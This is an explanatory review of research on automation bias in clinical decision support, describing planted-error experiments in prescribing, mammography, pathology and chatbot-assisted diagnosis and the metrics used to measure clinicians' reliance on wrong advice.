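# Automation bias in clinical decision support: how clinicians respond when diagnostic AI is wrong

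## What automation bias is and how a planted-error experiment works

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output instead of searching for and weighing the evidence oneself. Psychologists studying aircraft cockpits named it in the 1990s. It is now a concern in medicine, where software suggests diagnoses, warns about drugs, marks suspicious spots on scans and drafts clinical notes, and is sometimes wrong. Doctors who stop checking the software's suggestions against the patient's findings lose the chance to catch its mistakes before they affect the patient. To find out how often clinicians catch or miss these mistakes, researchers mostly put errors into the software's output on purpose and observe how clinicians respond.

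Software of this kind is generally called clinical decision support. *The influence of explainable vs non-explainable clinical decision support systems* (Laxar, Eitenberger and colleagues, 2023) quotes a standard definition, under which such software supplies "knowledge and person-specific information, intelligently filtered or presented at appropriate times". This definition covers pop-ups about drug interactions and the examples in JD Supra's *(Don't Fear) the Regulator*, which include recommended orders, reminders about preventive care and summaries of patient data. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) points out that all of these supply interpretations. Unlike a laboratory analyser, which gives the clinician a number to interpret, decision support gives a suggestion or a risk estimate, which enters the clinician's deliberation directly.

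Large language models (LLMs), which read and write text and run chatbots such as ChatGPT, widened the category further. For *Black Box Warning*, an early warning to infectious disease specialists, Schwartz, Link and colleagues (2023) asked GPT-3.5 for a plan to treat a patient with HIV and fungal meningitis. The plan read well but contained two dangerous errors, and GPT-4 missed both when asked to assess it. Newer models have long since replaced these two, but the worry about fluent, confident and wrong advice dates from then.

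American regulation relies on the clinician as the safeguard against faulty recommendations. *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (Covington, 2026) sets out the criteria that keep decision support outside medical-device rules. One criterion is that the software should let professionals review the basis of a recommendation for themselves, so that they do not rely primarily on it. The Food and Drug Administration has pointed to automation bias as a reason for such review, especially when time is short. The experiments examine whether clinicians who can review a recommendation actually do so.

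### From the cockpit to the clinic

In *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues had pilots of highly computerised aircraft fly scenarios in which the automation could lead them into error. They described the bias as using the machine's signals as a "heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking", meaning a rule of thumb that saves the work of looking. The bias can lead to commission errors, in which a person follows a tool's wrong advice, and omission errors, in which a person misses a problem because the tool did not flag it.

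This is not limited to pilots. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick put 80 student volunteers in a basic flight simulator and gave half of them an automated aid. According to Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics* (2000), the students with the aid had a far lower response rate than those with only their flight instruments.

Automation bias is often discussed alongside a related term, automation complacency. *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety* (2019) uses it to mean that people are least likely to catch an error when the system has generally been reliable, when they are handling several tasks and when they are at the end of a shift. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, treat complacency and automation bias as overlapping phenomena that both centre on attention. In laboratory studies, some people followed wrong advice even after opening all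 the information that would have exposed it, an effect known as "looking but not seeing". A clinician who opens the chart may therefore still miss the error.

### A worked example: wrong alerts in electronic prescribing

Both kinds of error show up clearly in *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* (Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues, 2017). The experiment recruited 120 students in the last two years of Australian medical degrees, who were about to start work as junior doctors. Each student used a simulated prescribing system to work through nine vignettes, or written patient cases. Each vignette gave a short history and a list of medicines to prescribe, one of which was unsafe for that patient. The correct response was to leave out that medicine and prescribe the rest. A clinical pharmacist rated one of the nine errors as potentially lethal, five as serious and three as significant.

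In three of the vignettes, the students knew they had no decision support, and the researchers advised them to use a built-in drug reference to check for errors. In three others, the support was correct, and an alert appeared only when the student entered the unsafe medicine. In the remaining three, the support was incorrect, with no alert for the unsafe medicine and a false alert for a safe one. A student who then prescribed the unsafe medicine made an omission error, and a student who dropped the safe one made a commission error.

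The researchers told the students that the alerts were highly accurate but occasionally incorrect, and that they should always double-check with the drug reference, which they could open from the alert.

| | No support | Correct support | Wrong support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Omission errors (unsafe medicine missed) | 49.1% | 8.3% | 77.8% |
| Commission errors (safe medicine left out) | 7.4% | 5.3% | 64.3% |

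Students missed nearly half of the unsafe medicines with no software at all, so most of the 77.8% is not automation bias. The wrong support accounts for the difference, 28.7 percentage points. The commission error rate without support was only 7.4%, so the false alarms account for 56.9 points, about twice as much. The no-support vignettes make it possible to separate poor pharmacology from misplaced faith in the alerts, and studies without such a comparison need to be read with that in mind.

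Correct alerts reduced missed errors by 40.8 percentage points, which was more than wrong alerts increased them. If the rates in the table were fixed, alerts would reduce missed errors overall as long as they caught more than about 41% of errors. This calculation leaves out false alarms, and the rates are not fixed. Lyell and colleagues cite earlier work in which more accurate automation made people worse at noticing its failures. How common errors are in a study also changes how much people rely on the tool.

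The experiment's design may have inflated the omission errors. The missing alert and the false alarm came in the same vignette, so a student who saw the false alarm may have concluded that the system had already found the problem. The researchers also varied the difficulty by making some vignettes longer, with 17 pieces of information and eight medicines instead of six pieces and three medicines, and by interrupting some students to work out a dose. Neither change affected automation bias. But the longer vignettes hardly raised the number of missed errors even without decision support, so this was a weak test of difficulty. Lyell and colleagues decline to infer a rate for working hospitals, partly because no patient could be harmed in the experiment.

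Few studies preceded theirs. An early one examined electrocardiograms (ECGs), recordings of the heart's electrical activity that machines have long interpreted automatically. According to Schwartz and colleagues, clinicians accepted a wrong computer diagnosis of atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm, in a quarter of cases. In 10%, patients received unnecessary treatment with rhythm drugs and blood thinners. The study complements the simulations because these errors had consequences outside a laboratory.

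In 2012, Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt systematically reviewed the early evidence on how often automation bias occurs, what influences it and what reduces it. In their 2014 experiment, general practitioners chose drugs to prescribe in written scenarios and could change their answers after seeing advice. Wrong advice led them to change a significant number of right answers to wrong ones. Such a change is a harmful reversal, which some researchers call a negative consultation. The doctors were no more likely to follow wrong advice in harder scenarios.

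By 2017, researchers had tried to reduce automation bias by teaching people about it, exposing them to automation failures and prompting them to verify the output, all with little success according to Lyell and colleagues. In October 2026, Sánchez judged that the evidence of harm from relying on AI comes from isolated or weakly designed studies and is too limited to show how large the effects are or how long they last. That same month, Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues reported in *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* that critical care physicians often overcame poor AI advice.

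### How researchers build a planted-error study

A planted error, or injected error, is a mistake that researchers deliberately put into AI advice or AI-written text. The method has four steps, each of which involves judgement: choosing cases with a known answer, planting the errors, assigning the participants and scoring their decisions.

Researchers first need cases with known answers, because otherwise they cannot say what counts as an error. Lyell and colleagues had doctors and pharmacists help write the vignettes and a consultant review them, to ensure that the unsafe medicine was unambiguously unsafe and everything else on the list was fine. Some decisions have no known correct answer. In sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, nobody knows the ideal dose of fluids or of vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure) for a particular patient. In *Safety of human-AI cooperative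 decision-making within intensive care*, Festor, Nagendran and colleagues (2025) therefore planted doses so extreme, too high or too low, that they could call them unsafe. Extreme errors are easy to spot, however, and the researchers acknowledge that their figures may overstate how often physicians would stop bad advice.

Writers on this subject use the phrase "case-based reasoning" in two senses. It can mean that a clinician reasons from the history and findings of a single patient or vignette towards a diagnosis. Sánchez describes this as moving between quick recognition of a familiar pattern and slower, deliberate testing of hypotheses. In computing, it means that a tool retrieves similar past cases and uses them to support its answer. One of the explanations on Festor and colleagues' AI screen was close to this second sense. It listed the three training examples that had supposedly influenced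 the recommendation most.

Researchers can plant errors by writing the advice themselves, as Festor and colleagues did, or by selecting real mistakes made by a working model. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023) used real mistakes in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*. Their model distinguished fake hotel reviews from genuine ones with 86% accuracy, and they selected reviews so that it was wrong on half of those each participant saw. Writing the advice gives researchers more control, but the errors they invent may not resemble those a real system makes. Seven of the 22 experiments reviewed in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) used simulated AI.

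Researchers must also decide how often the advice is wrong, and when. Festor and colleagues made four of their six recommendations safe and always put a safe one first, so that the physicians would begin with some trust in the tool. They told the physicians it was an AI that had done well on past data, and revealed afterwards that they had made up the advice. Without some deception of this kind, participants would know to look for the planted errors.

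Participants may then serve as their own comparison, as in the prescribing experiment, where every student met every condition in random order. Alternatively, researchers can split participants into groups. *An online randomised controlled trial of prognosticating imminent death in advanced cancer* (Bruun, White and colleagues, 2022) randomly divided 283 palliative care professionals into two groups and gave both identical advice. One group believed the advice came from an algorithm and the other believed it came from a fellow clinician, so any difference between the groups had to come from the label. Few studies in the wider field use clinicians. Raees and Papangelis found that 20 of their 22 experiments used novices, mostly lay people or paid online workers.

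Scoring is simple if only the correctness of the final decision counts, but harder if participants can do something other than accept or reject the advice. In a hospital, the usual third option is escalation, which means passing the decision to a more senior or a second clinician, or moving the patient to more urgent care. Festor and colleagues allowed for this by asking each physician, before and after the AI's recommendation, whether they wanted support from a senior colleague, or a second opinion if they were already senior.

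### Two reliance rates

It is hard to judge reliance from a final answer alone. If a doctor and an AI both reach the wrong diagnosis, the doctor may have followed the AI or may have been wrong from the start. Schemmer and colleagues argue that this difference matters ethically as well as statistically. Their solution is to record a first answer, show the advice, and then record a final answer. Participants answered in similar steps in 20 of the 22 experiments reviewed by Raees and Papangelis.

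With each answer and each piece of advice either right or wrong, there are eight possible sequences. Schemmer and colleagues set aside the four in which the first answer and the advice are both right or both wrong, since agreement reveals nothing about who is leading whom. Four remain. Imagine a clinician who meets 32 cases of this sort:

| First answer | AI advice | Final answer | Cases | What happened |
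|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Correct | Correct | 12 | Adopted correct advice |
| Wrong | Correct | Wrong | 8 | Under-reliance |
| Correct | Wrong | Correct | 9 | Resisted wrong advice |
| Correct | Wrong | Wrong | 3 | Harmful reversal |

Adoption of correct advice is how often the clinician switches to the advice when their first answer is wrong and the advice is correct. Here that happens in 12 of 20 cases, or 60%. Resistance to wrong advice is how often the clinician keeps their first answer when it is correct and the advice is wrong, here in 9 of 12 cases, or 75%. Researchers call these rates relative AI reliance (RAIR) and relative self-reliance (RSR). An experiment on citations in dermatology has also used them.

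The two rates need to be read together, because a clinician who ignores every suggestion resists all the wrong advice but adopts none of the correct advice, and one who accepts every suggestion does the reverse. In the hotel-review experiment, participants who saw the AI's verdict without an explanation had an adoption rate of 29.6% and a resistance rate of 71.9%. Schemmer and colleagues read the high resistance as a sign that people could recognise wrong advice. But these participants still switched to wrong advice 28.1% of the time, almost as often as they switched to correct advice, which looks more like general stubbornness than discernment. Participants who also saw the words that had influenced the model's verdict switched to correct advice 38.9% of the time and to wrong advice 30.6% of the time, a wider but still modest gap.

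Researchers define over-reliance in different ways. Under an older definition, which Raees and Papangelis call the traditional view, any wrong final answer that agrees with wrong advice counts as over-reliance, even if the person was wrong before seeing the advice. Schemmer and colleagues count only harmful reversals, in which the person abandons a correct answer for the wrong advice. Of the 22 experiments, ten used each definition, so two "over-reliance" percentages may not be comparable.

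The rates are harder to apply to diagnosis because they require each answer to be right or wrong, and clinicians often produce a differential diagnosis, a ranked list of conditions that could explain a patient's findings. Advice can move the right condition from fourth place to second, or push it off the list, and a researcher has to decide which of these changes count as a switch. Raees and Papangelis note that measures of reliance on AI that generates text remain largely unexplored.

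### The influence formula

Some decisions are numbers: a dose, or a probability of survival. For these, researchers measure how far the clinician moves towards the advice:

influence = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

Say a doctor puts a patient's chance of surviving two weeks at 40%, sees the algorithm's estimate of 80%, and then settles on 50%. The doctor moved 10 points out of a possible 40, so the influence of the advice is 0.25. A value of 0 means the advice changed nothing, and 1 means the doctor adopted it entirely. Festor and colleagues credit the formula to the psychologist Yaniv, and many papers call the result "weight of advice".

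If the first estimate already equals the advice, the formula divides by zero, and researchers drop the case. If the doctor in the example overshoots the advice and ends at 90%, the result is 1.25, which Bruun and colleagues would cap at 1. In their trial, the average influence was 0.37. It was 0.44 when clinicians thought the advice came from an algorithm and 0.31 when they thought the same advice came from a colleague.

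Laxar and colleagues had 32 physicians in Vienna estimate the survival of 59 critically ill patients from their charts, before and after computer advice. The median influence of the advice was 0.33, meaning a shift of a third of the way from the physician's first estimate toward the computer's. But physicians tended either to dismiss the advice or to move about halfway toward it. They left their estimate unchanged in 30% of cases, and the median influence in the rest was 0.5. The advice affected their estimates even though they reported low overall trust in the software, with a median rating of 4 out of 10.

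The formula does not account for whether the advice was correct. An influence of 0.5 is desirable when the algorithm is right but dangerous when it is wrong, so a planted-error study must calculate influence separately for correct and wrong advice to measure automation bias.

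## Wrong AI suggestions in reading mammograms and pathology slides

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms with suggestions that the radiologists believed came from a newly developed AI product. The product did not exist, and the researchers simulated its suggestions.

Each suggestion was a category from the Breast Imaging Reporting and Data System (BI-RADS), the standard scale on which radiologists record how suspicious a mammogram looks. Category 1 means nothing abnormal was found, and category 2 means a harmless finding. Women in both categories return to routine screening. Category 3 means probably benign and usually leads to another scan about six months later. Category 4 means suspicious enough for a biopsy, and category 5 strongly suggests cancer. Categories 0 and 6 cover incomplete examinations and cancers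 already confirmed by biopsy. A category helps doctors decide what to do next, but it is not a diagnosis, as RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023) points out.

The first 10 mammograms came with the correct category, to give the radiologists reason to trust the system. Twelve of the next 40 came with a wrong category.

| Radiologists | Number | Accuracy with a correct suggestion | Accuracy with a wrong suggestion |
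|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 11 | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 11 | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 5 | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Of the 12 mammograms with a wrong suggestion, inexperienced radiologists rated two or three correctly on average, while very experienced radiologists rated five or six correctly. The very experienced group averaged more than 15 years of practice, and Dratsch told RSNA it was surprising that the system swayed even them.

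Inexperienced radiologists were especially likely to follow a suggestion that was too high. They scored 4.0 on the study's measure of bias for such suggestions, compared with 2.4 for moderately experienced radiologists and 1.2 for very experienced ones. In a clinic, these errors would lead to needless scans and biopsies.

The radiologists saw the AI's suggestions for all 50 mammograms, so we don't know how they would have rated the same 12 without them. They would probably have rated some of the 12 wrong anyway, just as the students in the prescribing experiment would have missed many of the errors without decision support. Still, the difficulty of these mammograms alone is unlikely to explain a fall from 80% to 20%. The scoring also treats all wrong categories alike, so a 2 in place of a 1 counts as much as a 2 in place of a 5, although the first mistake changes nothing for the patient.

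Sánchez adds that 12 errors in 40 is a far higher error rate than that of systems in clinical use, and that no patient's care depended on the readings. He compares the experiment with MASAI, a Swedish trial that randomly assigned about 106,000 women to AI-supported or standard reading of their screening mammograms. Radiologists with AI support found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under standard reading, and cleared healthy women just as reliably. So radiologists who are easily misled by wrong suggestions can still find more cancers with AI than without it, as long as the AI is seldom wrong.

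Milder errors mislead radiologists less often. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* describes an experiment in Milan, led by radiologist Filippo Pesapane, in which six breast radiologists read 200 mammograms. This time the AI was real, but the researchers secretly moved 30% of its categories up or down by one. The radiologists followed the altered category in 36.1% of cases when they saw it before making their own decision, and in 33.9% when they saw it afterwards. Half of the examinations showed cancer, and the researchers warn against treating these percentages as rates for ordinary screening.

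### Cancers that the software does not mark

A reader who follows a wrong category makes a commission error. Screening software can also cause omission errors, because many systems mark suspicious spots and leave the rest blank. Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026), in *Automation bias in action*, tested this with 10 readers from the British breast screening programme, who had a median of 14 years' experience. The readers judged 60 mammograms alone and again six weeks later with a commercial system. The researchers chose a set that included many of the system's real mistakes: 14 cancers it had missed and 14 healthy mammograms on which it had marked something.

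On the cancers the system missed, the readers' median sensitivity (the share of cancers they caught) fell from 71% alone to 39% with the AI. This drop is better evidence of automation bias than the drop in the simulated study because the unaided round provides a comparison, although it rests on only 14 cancers. Eye-tracking cameras recorded slightly fewer fixations per second on these images, 0.44 instead of 0.47.

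False marks had the opposite effect. On the healthy mammograms with a false mark, specificity (the share of healthy women whom readers correctly cleared) rose from 21% to 39%. In one example from AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, the system put three marks on a healthy mammogram, with suspicion scores of 35, 35 and 10 out of 100. Six of the ten readers wrongly flagged the image when working alone, but only two did with the AI. One possible reason for the rise in specificity is that low scores on worrying spots reassured readers. The AI may also have made them more willing to clear women in general, which would lower sensitivity and raise specificity.

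### Tumour cell estimates against the clock

Pathologists face a similar problem when they estimate the percentage of tumour cells in a tissue sample. Genetic tests that guide cancer treatment need a minimum percentage, often 25%. If a pathologist overestimates it and sends a sample with too few tumour cells, the test can miss a mutation.

Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, had 28 pathology experts, more than half with over 15 years' experience, estimate this percentage on 20 images. They first worked alone, then repeated the task two weeks later with an AI's estimate on the screen, producing 560 assisted assessments. The AI was a working model that counted cells, so its mistakes arose naturally. It was highly accurate on about half of the images and made substantial errors on the rest, partly because they came from different collections than its training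 data.

The researchers counted an estimate as correct if it fell on the same side of the 25% line as the true value. In 67 of the 560 AI-assisted assessments, an expert moved their estimate across the line to agree with the AI. Of these changes, 29 corrected a mistake and 38, about 7% of all assisted assessments, made a correct estimate wrong. The AI still reduced the experts' average error from 13.6 to 11.7 percentage points when they had no time pressure.

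Some of the 38 reversals may be due to ordinary inconsistency. An expert who estimates 27% one day may well say 23% two weeks later. The experiment had no second unaided round to measure how often this happens.

For half of the images in each round, the experts had a 10-second countdown. Harmful reversals occurred in 19 of 280 assessments both with and without the countdown. In those cases, the estimates were off by an average of 27.8 percentage points with the countdown and 19.4 without it. Rosbach and colleagues conclude that time pressure makes automation bias more severe, but they did not test the difference statistically. With only 19 cases in each condition and widely varying errors, it could be due to chance.

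Rosbach and colleagues have stronger evidence that experts rely more on the AI when hurried. Average reliance, measured with a variant of the influence formula, rose from 0.48 without the countdown to 0.54 with it, a statistically significant difference. They note that pathologists at work are usually short of time because of the number of cases waiting, and a countdown on each image may not have the same effect.

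### A lung pathology trial in which the AI was rarely wrong

*A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested PulmoFoundation, an AI model that reads digitised slides of lung tissue. Eight pathologists at a hospital in Guangzhou diagnosed 658 cases twice, once alone and once with the model's answer on screen, with a four-week break between rounds. Half the pathologists had the AI in the first round and half in the second. They decided whether a tumour had started in the lung or spread there, whether a sample taken during surgery was malignant, which of two common lung cancers a patient had, or which organ a tumour had spread from.

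The AI raised the pathologists' accuracy from 83.2% to 91.7%. Its answer was wrong in 120 of the 5,264 assisted readings (2.3%). Every pathologist read every case, so those 120 readings come from 15 cases.

In 93 of the 120 readings, the pathologist's diagnosis matched the AI's wrong answer. Guo and colleagues describe this as adopting the wrong label 77.5% of the time, but in 81 of the 93, the same pathologist had also been wrong without the AI. Three of the four questions had only two possible answers, so on those, a pathologist and a model that were both wrong had to agree. Only 12 readings changed from a correct diagnosis without the AI to the model's wrong answer with it.

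Those 12 readings are only 0.2% of the total, but the model was seldom wrong when the pathologist had been right without it. The published totals allow an estimate of how often that happened. An accuracy of 91.7% with the AI means about 4,827 correct diagnoses. In 4,327 of these, the model was right and the pathologist was right both with and without it. In another 477, the pathologist had been wrong without the AI. In the remaining 23 or so, the pathologist was right both times although the model was wrong. Adding the 12 readings in which the wrong answer prevailed gives about 35, so pathologists resisted wrong advice roughly 66% of the time.

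By the same totals, under-reliance led to far more wrong diagnoses in this trial than automation bias did. The model's answer was correct in 97.7% of readings, but the pathologists who could see it were correct in only 91.7%. They gave a wrong diagnosis about 340 times when the correct one was on the screen.

The four pathologists who had the AI first made their unaided diagnoses a month after the assisted ones, so a "reversal" in their case is a difference between two readings rather than a change of mind.

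### Why the results differ so much

The 7% in the tumour cell experiment and the 0.2% in the lung trial are shares of all assisted readings, including those in which the AI was right. The mammography figures cover only wrong suggestions, so they cannot be compared directly with either number. In the lung trial, the rate is about a third among readings where the AI was wrong and the pathologist had been right without it. That is much closer to the Milan results, though still well below what the accuracy figures of Dratsch and colleagues suggest.

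Part of the remaining gap is probably due to which images the errors occur on. Researchers who plant errors can put them on images that most radiologists would have read correctly. A real model tends to fail on difficult images, which people also get wrong, so there are fewer correct readings for its errors to change. The pathologists in Guangzhou had been wrong without the model's help in about 85 of the 120 readings in which the model failed.

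The form of the answer also affects how much of the AI's influence a study records. A radiologist who moves one step along the BI-RADS scale has given a wrong category. A pathologist who lowers an estimate from 60% tumour cells to 40% because of the AI does not count as a reversal, because the estimate has not crossed the 25% line. In a choice between two diagnoses, the AI affects the score only if the pathologist switches to its diagnosis.

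The unaided reading, which the simulated mammography study lacked, may not explain the lower rates in pathology. It let the researchers detect reversals, but the experts in the tumour cell experiment had made their own estimates two weeks earlier, on 20 similar images, and probably remembered few of them when the AI's figure appeared. In Milan, where the radiologists did make a first reading before seeing some of the altered categories, they followed the wrong advice almost as often.

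The interfaces also differed in how easily a reader could check the AI. Rosbach and colleagues displayed the individual cells the model had detected, so an expert could see when it had marked healthy cells as tumour. The mammography study showed a heatmap along with the category. The pathologists in Guangzhou saw only the model's answer, without a confidence level, but had no time limit for each case. Sánchez hypothesises that AI helps most when clinicians can easily check its output, but notes that this is untested. These comparisons cannot confirm it because the experiments differed in too many other ways.

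Trust fits the pattern less well. Ten correct suggestions in a row may have made the radiologists more willing to follow the wrong ones. But users in the lung trial had much better grounds for trust, because the model was right almost all the time, and they still rejected hundreds of its correct answers.

### What experience protects against

More experienced readers followed wrong advice less often in both mammography experiments that compared experience groups. In Milan, when radiologists saw the AI's category first, the least experienced followed wrong advice 41.7% of the time and the most experienced 30.0%. Each group had only two radiologists, and AuntMinnieEurope cautions against giving that difference much weight. The simulated study found a larger gap, but it had only five very experienced readers.

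In the tumour cell experiment, reliance on the AI fell by 0.06 with each step up in experience, a total drop of 0.18 from pathologists with under five years to those with over 15. Because this measure covers good advice as well as bad, it is evidence that experienced pathologists rely on the AI less, but not that they are better at spotting its mistakes. Rosbach and colleagues warn that such pathologists may also disregard accurate advice. In the lung trial, the AI raised accuracy by 4.4 percentage points for senior pathologists and 12.5 for junior ones. Some of that difference may reflect how much room each group had to improve.

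Experts who were more confident when working alone relied on the AI slightly less, while those who were more confident when working with it relied on it more. Average confidence rose when the AI was present, both in this experiment and in the lung trial. A pathologist's confidence in an AI-assisted diagnosis is therefore poor evidence that they have checked it.

If experience protects readers by giving them an opinion of their own, the protection depends on their ability to read without AI, which regular use of AI might weaken. Experience also seems to protect better against a wrong suggestion than against a missing one, because a very experienced radiologist can disagree with a category 4 but has no suggestion to question when the AI leaves a cancer unmarked. The screening readers studied by Taib and colleagues had a median of 14 years' experience, and when they used the AI they missed most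 of the cancers it had missed.

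## Planted errors in chatbot advice on diagnosis

A chatbot that suggests a diagnosis usually gives reasons, which a physician can compare with the patient's history and test results. This should make its mistakes easier to catch than a wrong category on a mammogram. Qazi and colleagues ran a randomised trial in Pakistan in the summer of 2025 to test whether physicians catch such mistakes. They published it in *NEJM AI* the following April as *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*.

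The 44 physicians had all completed a 20-hour course on what LLMs can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the answers critically. Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six vignettes, in person or over a video link. For every vignette, the researchers offered a recommendation from ChatGPT (GPT-4o), which physicians could read or ignore. They could also use conventional reference sources.

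The researchers randomly chose 22 of the physicians to receive ChatGPT's recommendations unaltered. For the other 22, they planted errors in three of the six recommendations. The registry entry, ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning*, describes these errors as subtle but clinically significant, and as ones trained doctors should be able to identify. The researchers presented the vignettes in random order so that nobody could work out a pattern.

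Bihorac (2026), in *When you work with intelligent machines, who gets to name the diagnosis*, describes a case from the trial's supplement, a 55-year-old woman with drooping eyelids, trouble swallowing and weakness that worsened during the day. Her blood contained antibodies associated with myasthenia gravis, a treatable disease in which the immune system disrupts signals from the nerves to the muscles. The altered recommendation was amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), a fatal disease of the nerve cells that control movement. It cited as evidence an electromyogram, a recording of the muscles' electrical activity, which the physicians had never received.

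A physician who knew some neurology could reject ALS because the antibodies and drooping eyelids fit myasthenia gravis much better. Even a physician without that knowledge could check the vignette and see that the electromyogram wasn't in it.

### How the physicians' answers were scored

*Trust or Verify?* (AEA RCT Registry, 2025), which the researchers filed before the trial began, sets out the scoring. For each vignette, physicians named three possible diagnoses and listed the findings for and against each. They then chose the most likely diagnosis and proposed up to three next steps, such as further tests.

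Three physicians graded the answers without knowing which advice each participant had received. They gave one point for each plausible diagnosis. Supporting findings, opposing findings and next steps earned one point if partially correct and two if completely correct. The top diagnosis earned two points if it was the best answer and one if it was only reasonable. The researchers then converted the points to a percentage.

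A vignette was worth 23 points if the graders scored the findings separately for each diagnosis and scored each next step separately. Only two of those points were for the top diagnosis, so a physician could choose the wrong disease and still get a fairly good score for reasoning. The researchers also reported the accuracy of the top diagnosis on its own.

| | Unaltered advice | Errors in three of six | Adjusted gap (95% confidence interval) |
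|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | 14.0 points (8.3 to 19.7) |
| Accuracy of top diagnosis | 90.5% | 76.1% | 18.3 points (10.0 to 26.6) |

The adjusted gaps, which come from a statistical model, are somewhat larger than the simple differences of 11.6 and 14.4 points. The confidence intervals are wide because the groups were small, but even gaps at the lower ends would be large enough to matter to patients.

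### The effect on the three altered vignettes

These averages understate the effect of a wrong recommendation, because they include three vignettes on which both groups saw the same unaltered advice. The trial's abstract reports only the averages over all six. Since half of the vignettes contained planted errors, though, the overall gap must be the average of two smaller comparisons:

overall gap = (gap on unaltered vignettes + gap on altered vignettes) / 2

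If the planted errors had no effect on the unaltered vignettes, the gap on the altered ones must be 28 points to produce an overall gap of 14. This figure is a calculation, not a measured result, and starting from the simple difference of 11.6 points gives about 23 instead.

The assumption could be wrong in either direction. Physicians who noticed an error may have stopped trusting the correct recommendations too and scored lower on the unaltered vignettes, in which case the gap on the altered ones was less than 28 points. Or they may have become more careful and scored higher on the unaltered vignettes, which would put the gap above 28 points. Scores varied more in the group with planted errors (a standard deviation of 30.5 points, against 19.7 in the other group), which suggests that physicians in that group did well on some vignettes and badly on others.

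The same reasoning gives a rough estimate of how often physicians reached the right diagnosis despite a planted error. Each group made 132 diagnoses, and the group with planted errors got about 19 fewer right. If all 19 were among its 66 vignettes with planted errors, the physicians still diagnosed about 41 of those 66 (62%) correctly. In the simulated mammography study, inexperienced radiologists were correct only 20% of the time when the suggestion was wrong.

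One reason for the difference may be that the physicians did not have to look at the advice. According to NEJM Clinician, about 70% of participants in each group consulted ChatGPT. If the other 30% were unaffected, a 28-point gap across the whole group means a gap of about 40 points among those who consulted it. Gaube, Suresh and colleagues suggested in *Do as AI say* (2021) that giving AI advice only on request might reduce over-reliance. It may have done so here by keeping some physicians from seeing the errors, but the overall loss was still large.

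### Harm from wrong advice, or lost help from correct advice

Qazi and colleagues compared physicians given wrong advice with physicians given correct advice. Qazi (2026), in *Can AI Make Physicians Better at Diagnosis?*, a summary of a talk, describes the comparison group as "unassisted", but those physicians also had ChatGPT. The gap between the groups therefore does not measure the effect of wrong advice relative to no advice.

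If physicians scored 70% on a vignette without a chatbot, 85% with correct advice from it and 57% with wrong advice, the gap between correct and wrong advice would be 28 points. Only 13 of those points would be harm, measured as the drop from the score without the chatbot. The other 15 would be the benefit of correct advice, which physicians given wrong advice missed. The prescribing experiment by Lyell and colleagues could separate harm from missed benefit because students also worked without any decision support.

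An earlier trial by the same team suggests that the lost help could be large. In *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*, 58 physicians in Pakistan who had been trained to use LLMs diagnosed up to six vignettes, with either GPT-4o or conventional resources only. Those with GPT-4o scored 71.4% and those without it scored 42.6%. The adjusted difference was 27.5 percentage points. Both groups took about the same time per case.

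That benefit is almost exactly as large as the estimated loss on the altered vignettes, but the two trials differ too much to show that physicians with wrong advice did as well as they would have with no AI. Physicians who had unaltered advice scored 84.9% in the later trial, compared with 71.4% for those who used GPT-4o in the earlier one, so the vignettes, the physicians or the way they used the chatbot must have differed.

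Bihorac describes a 2023 study by Jabbour and colleagues in which 457 American clinicians evaluated patients with acute respiratory failure. When the clinicians saw predictions from a systematically biased AI model, their accuracy was 11.3 percentage points lower than without AI. The model was not a chatbot, but the study is better evidence of harm than the gap in the Pakistani trial because it includes a comparison with unaided accuracy.

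### Whether a colleague's mistake would mislead as much

The trial also had no group that believed the advice came from a person. Wrong advice from a colleague can mislead physicians too, so the trial may not have isolated automation bias. A physician who reads that an electromyogram points to ALS might be just as likely to accept it from a neurologist as from ChatGPT.

Testing this would take at least two more groups of physicians. They would receive exactly the same recommendations, with and without the planted errors, but would believe that a colleague had written them. The part of the effect due to automation would then be:

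(loss from errors labelled as AI) − (loss from errors labelled as human)

If scores fell by 14 points whether the advice was labeled as AI or human, the difference between the labels would be zero, and physicians would be accepting advice too readily from any source. If scores fell by 14 points under the AI label and 9 under the human label, 5 points of the drop would be attributable to the AI label. Adding a group that received no advice would show how much of each drop was harm relative to working unaided.

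Gaube and colleagues had already run the first part of this design with chest X-rays. They recruited 138 radiologists and 127 physicians in internal or emergency medicine, who see many chest X-rays but have less training in reading them. Each physician diagnosed eight cases, six with accurate advice and two with inaccurate advice. Human experts wrote all the advice, but half of the physicians believed it came from an AI system and the other half believed it came from an experienced radiologist.

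Inaccurate advice misled physicians whichever label it carried. Radiologists did about 40% better with accurate advice than with inaccurate advice, and the other physicians did about 38% better. The label did not significantly affect accuracy, nor did it significantly change the effect of inaccurate advice. Radiologists rated the advice lower in quality when they believed it came from an AI, but they followed it just as much.

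The physicians also differed widely. About 42% of the internal and emergency physicians gave a wrong diagnosis in both of their cases with inaccurate advice, as did 28% of the radiologists. Another 28% of the radiologists got both right. With only two such cases per person, some of this variation is luck. Gaube and colleagues suggest that the physicians fixed on the diagnosis they were given and then looked for findings that supported it, though this could happen with any adviser.

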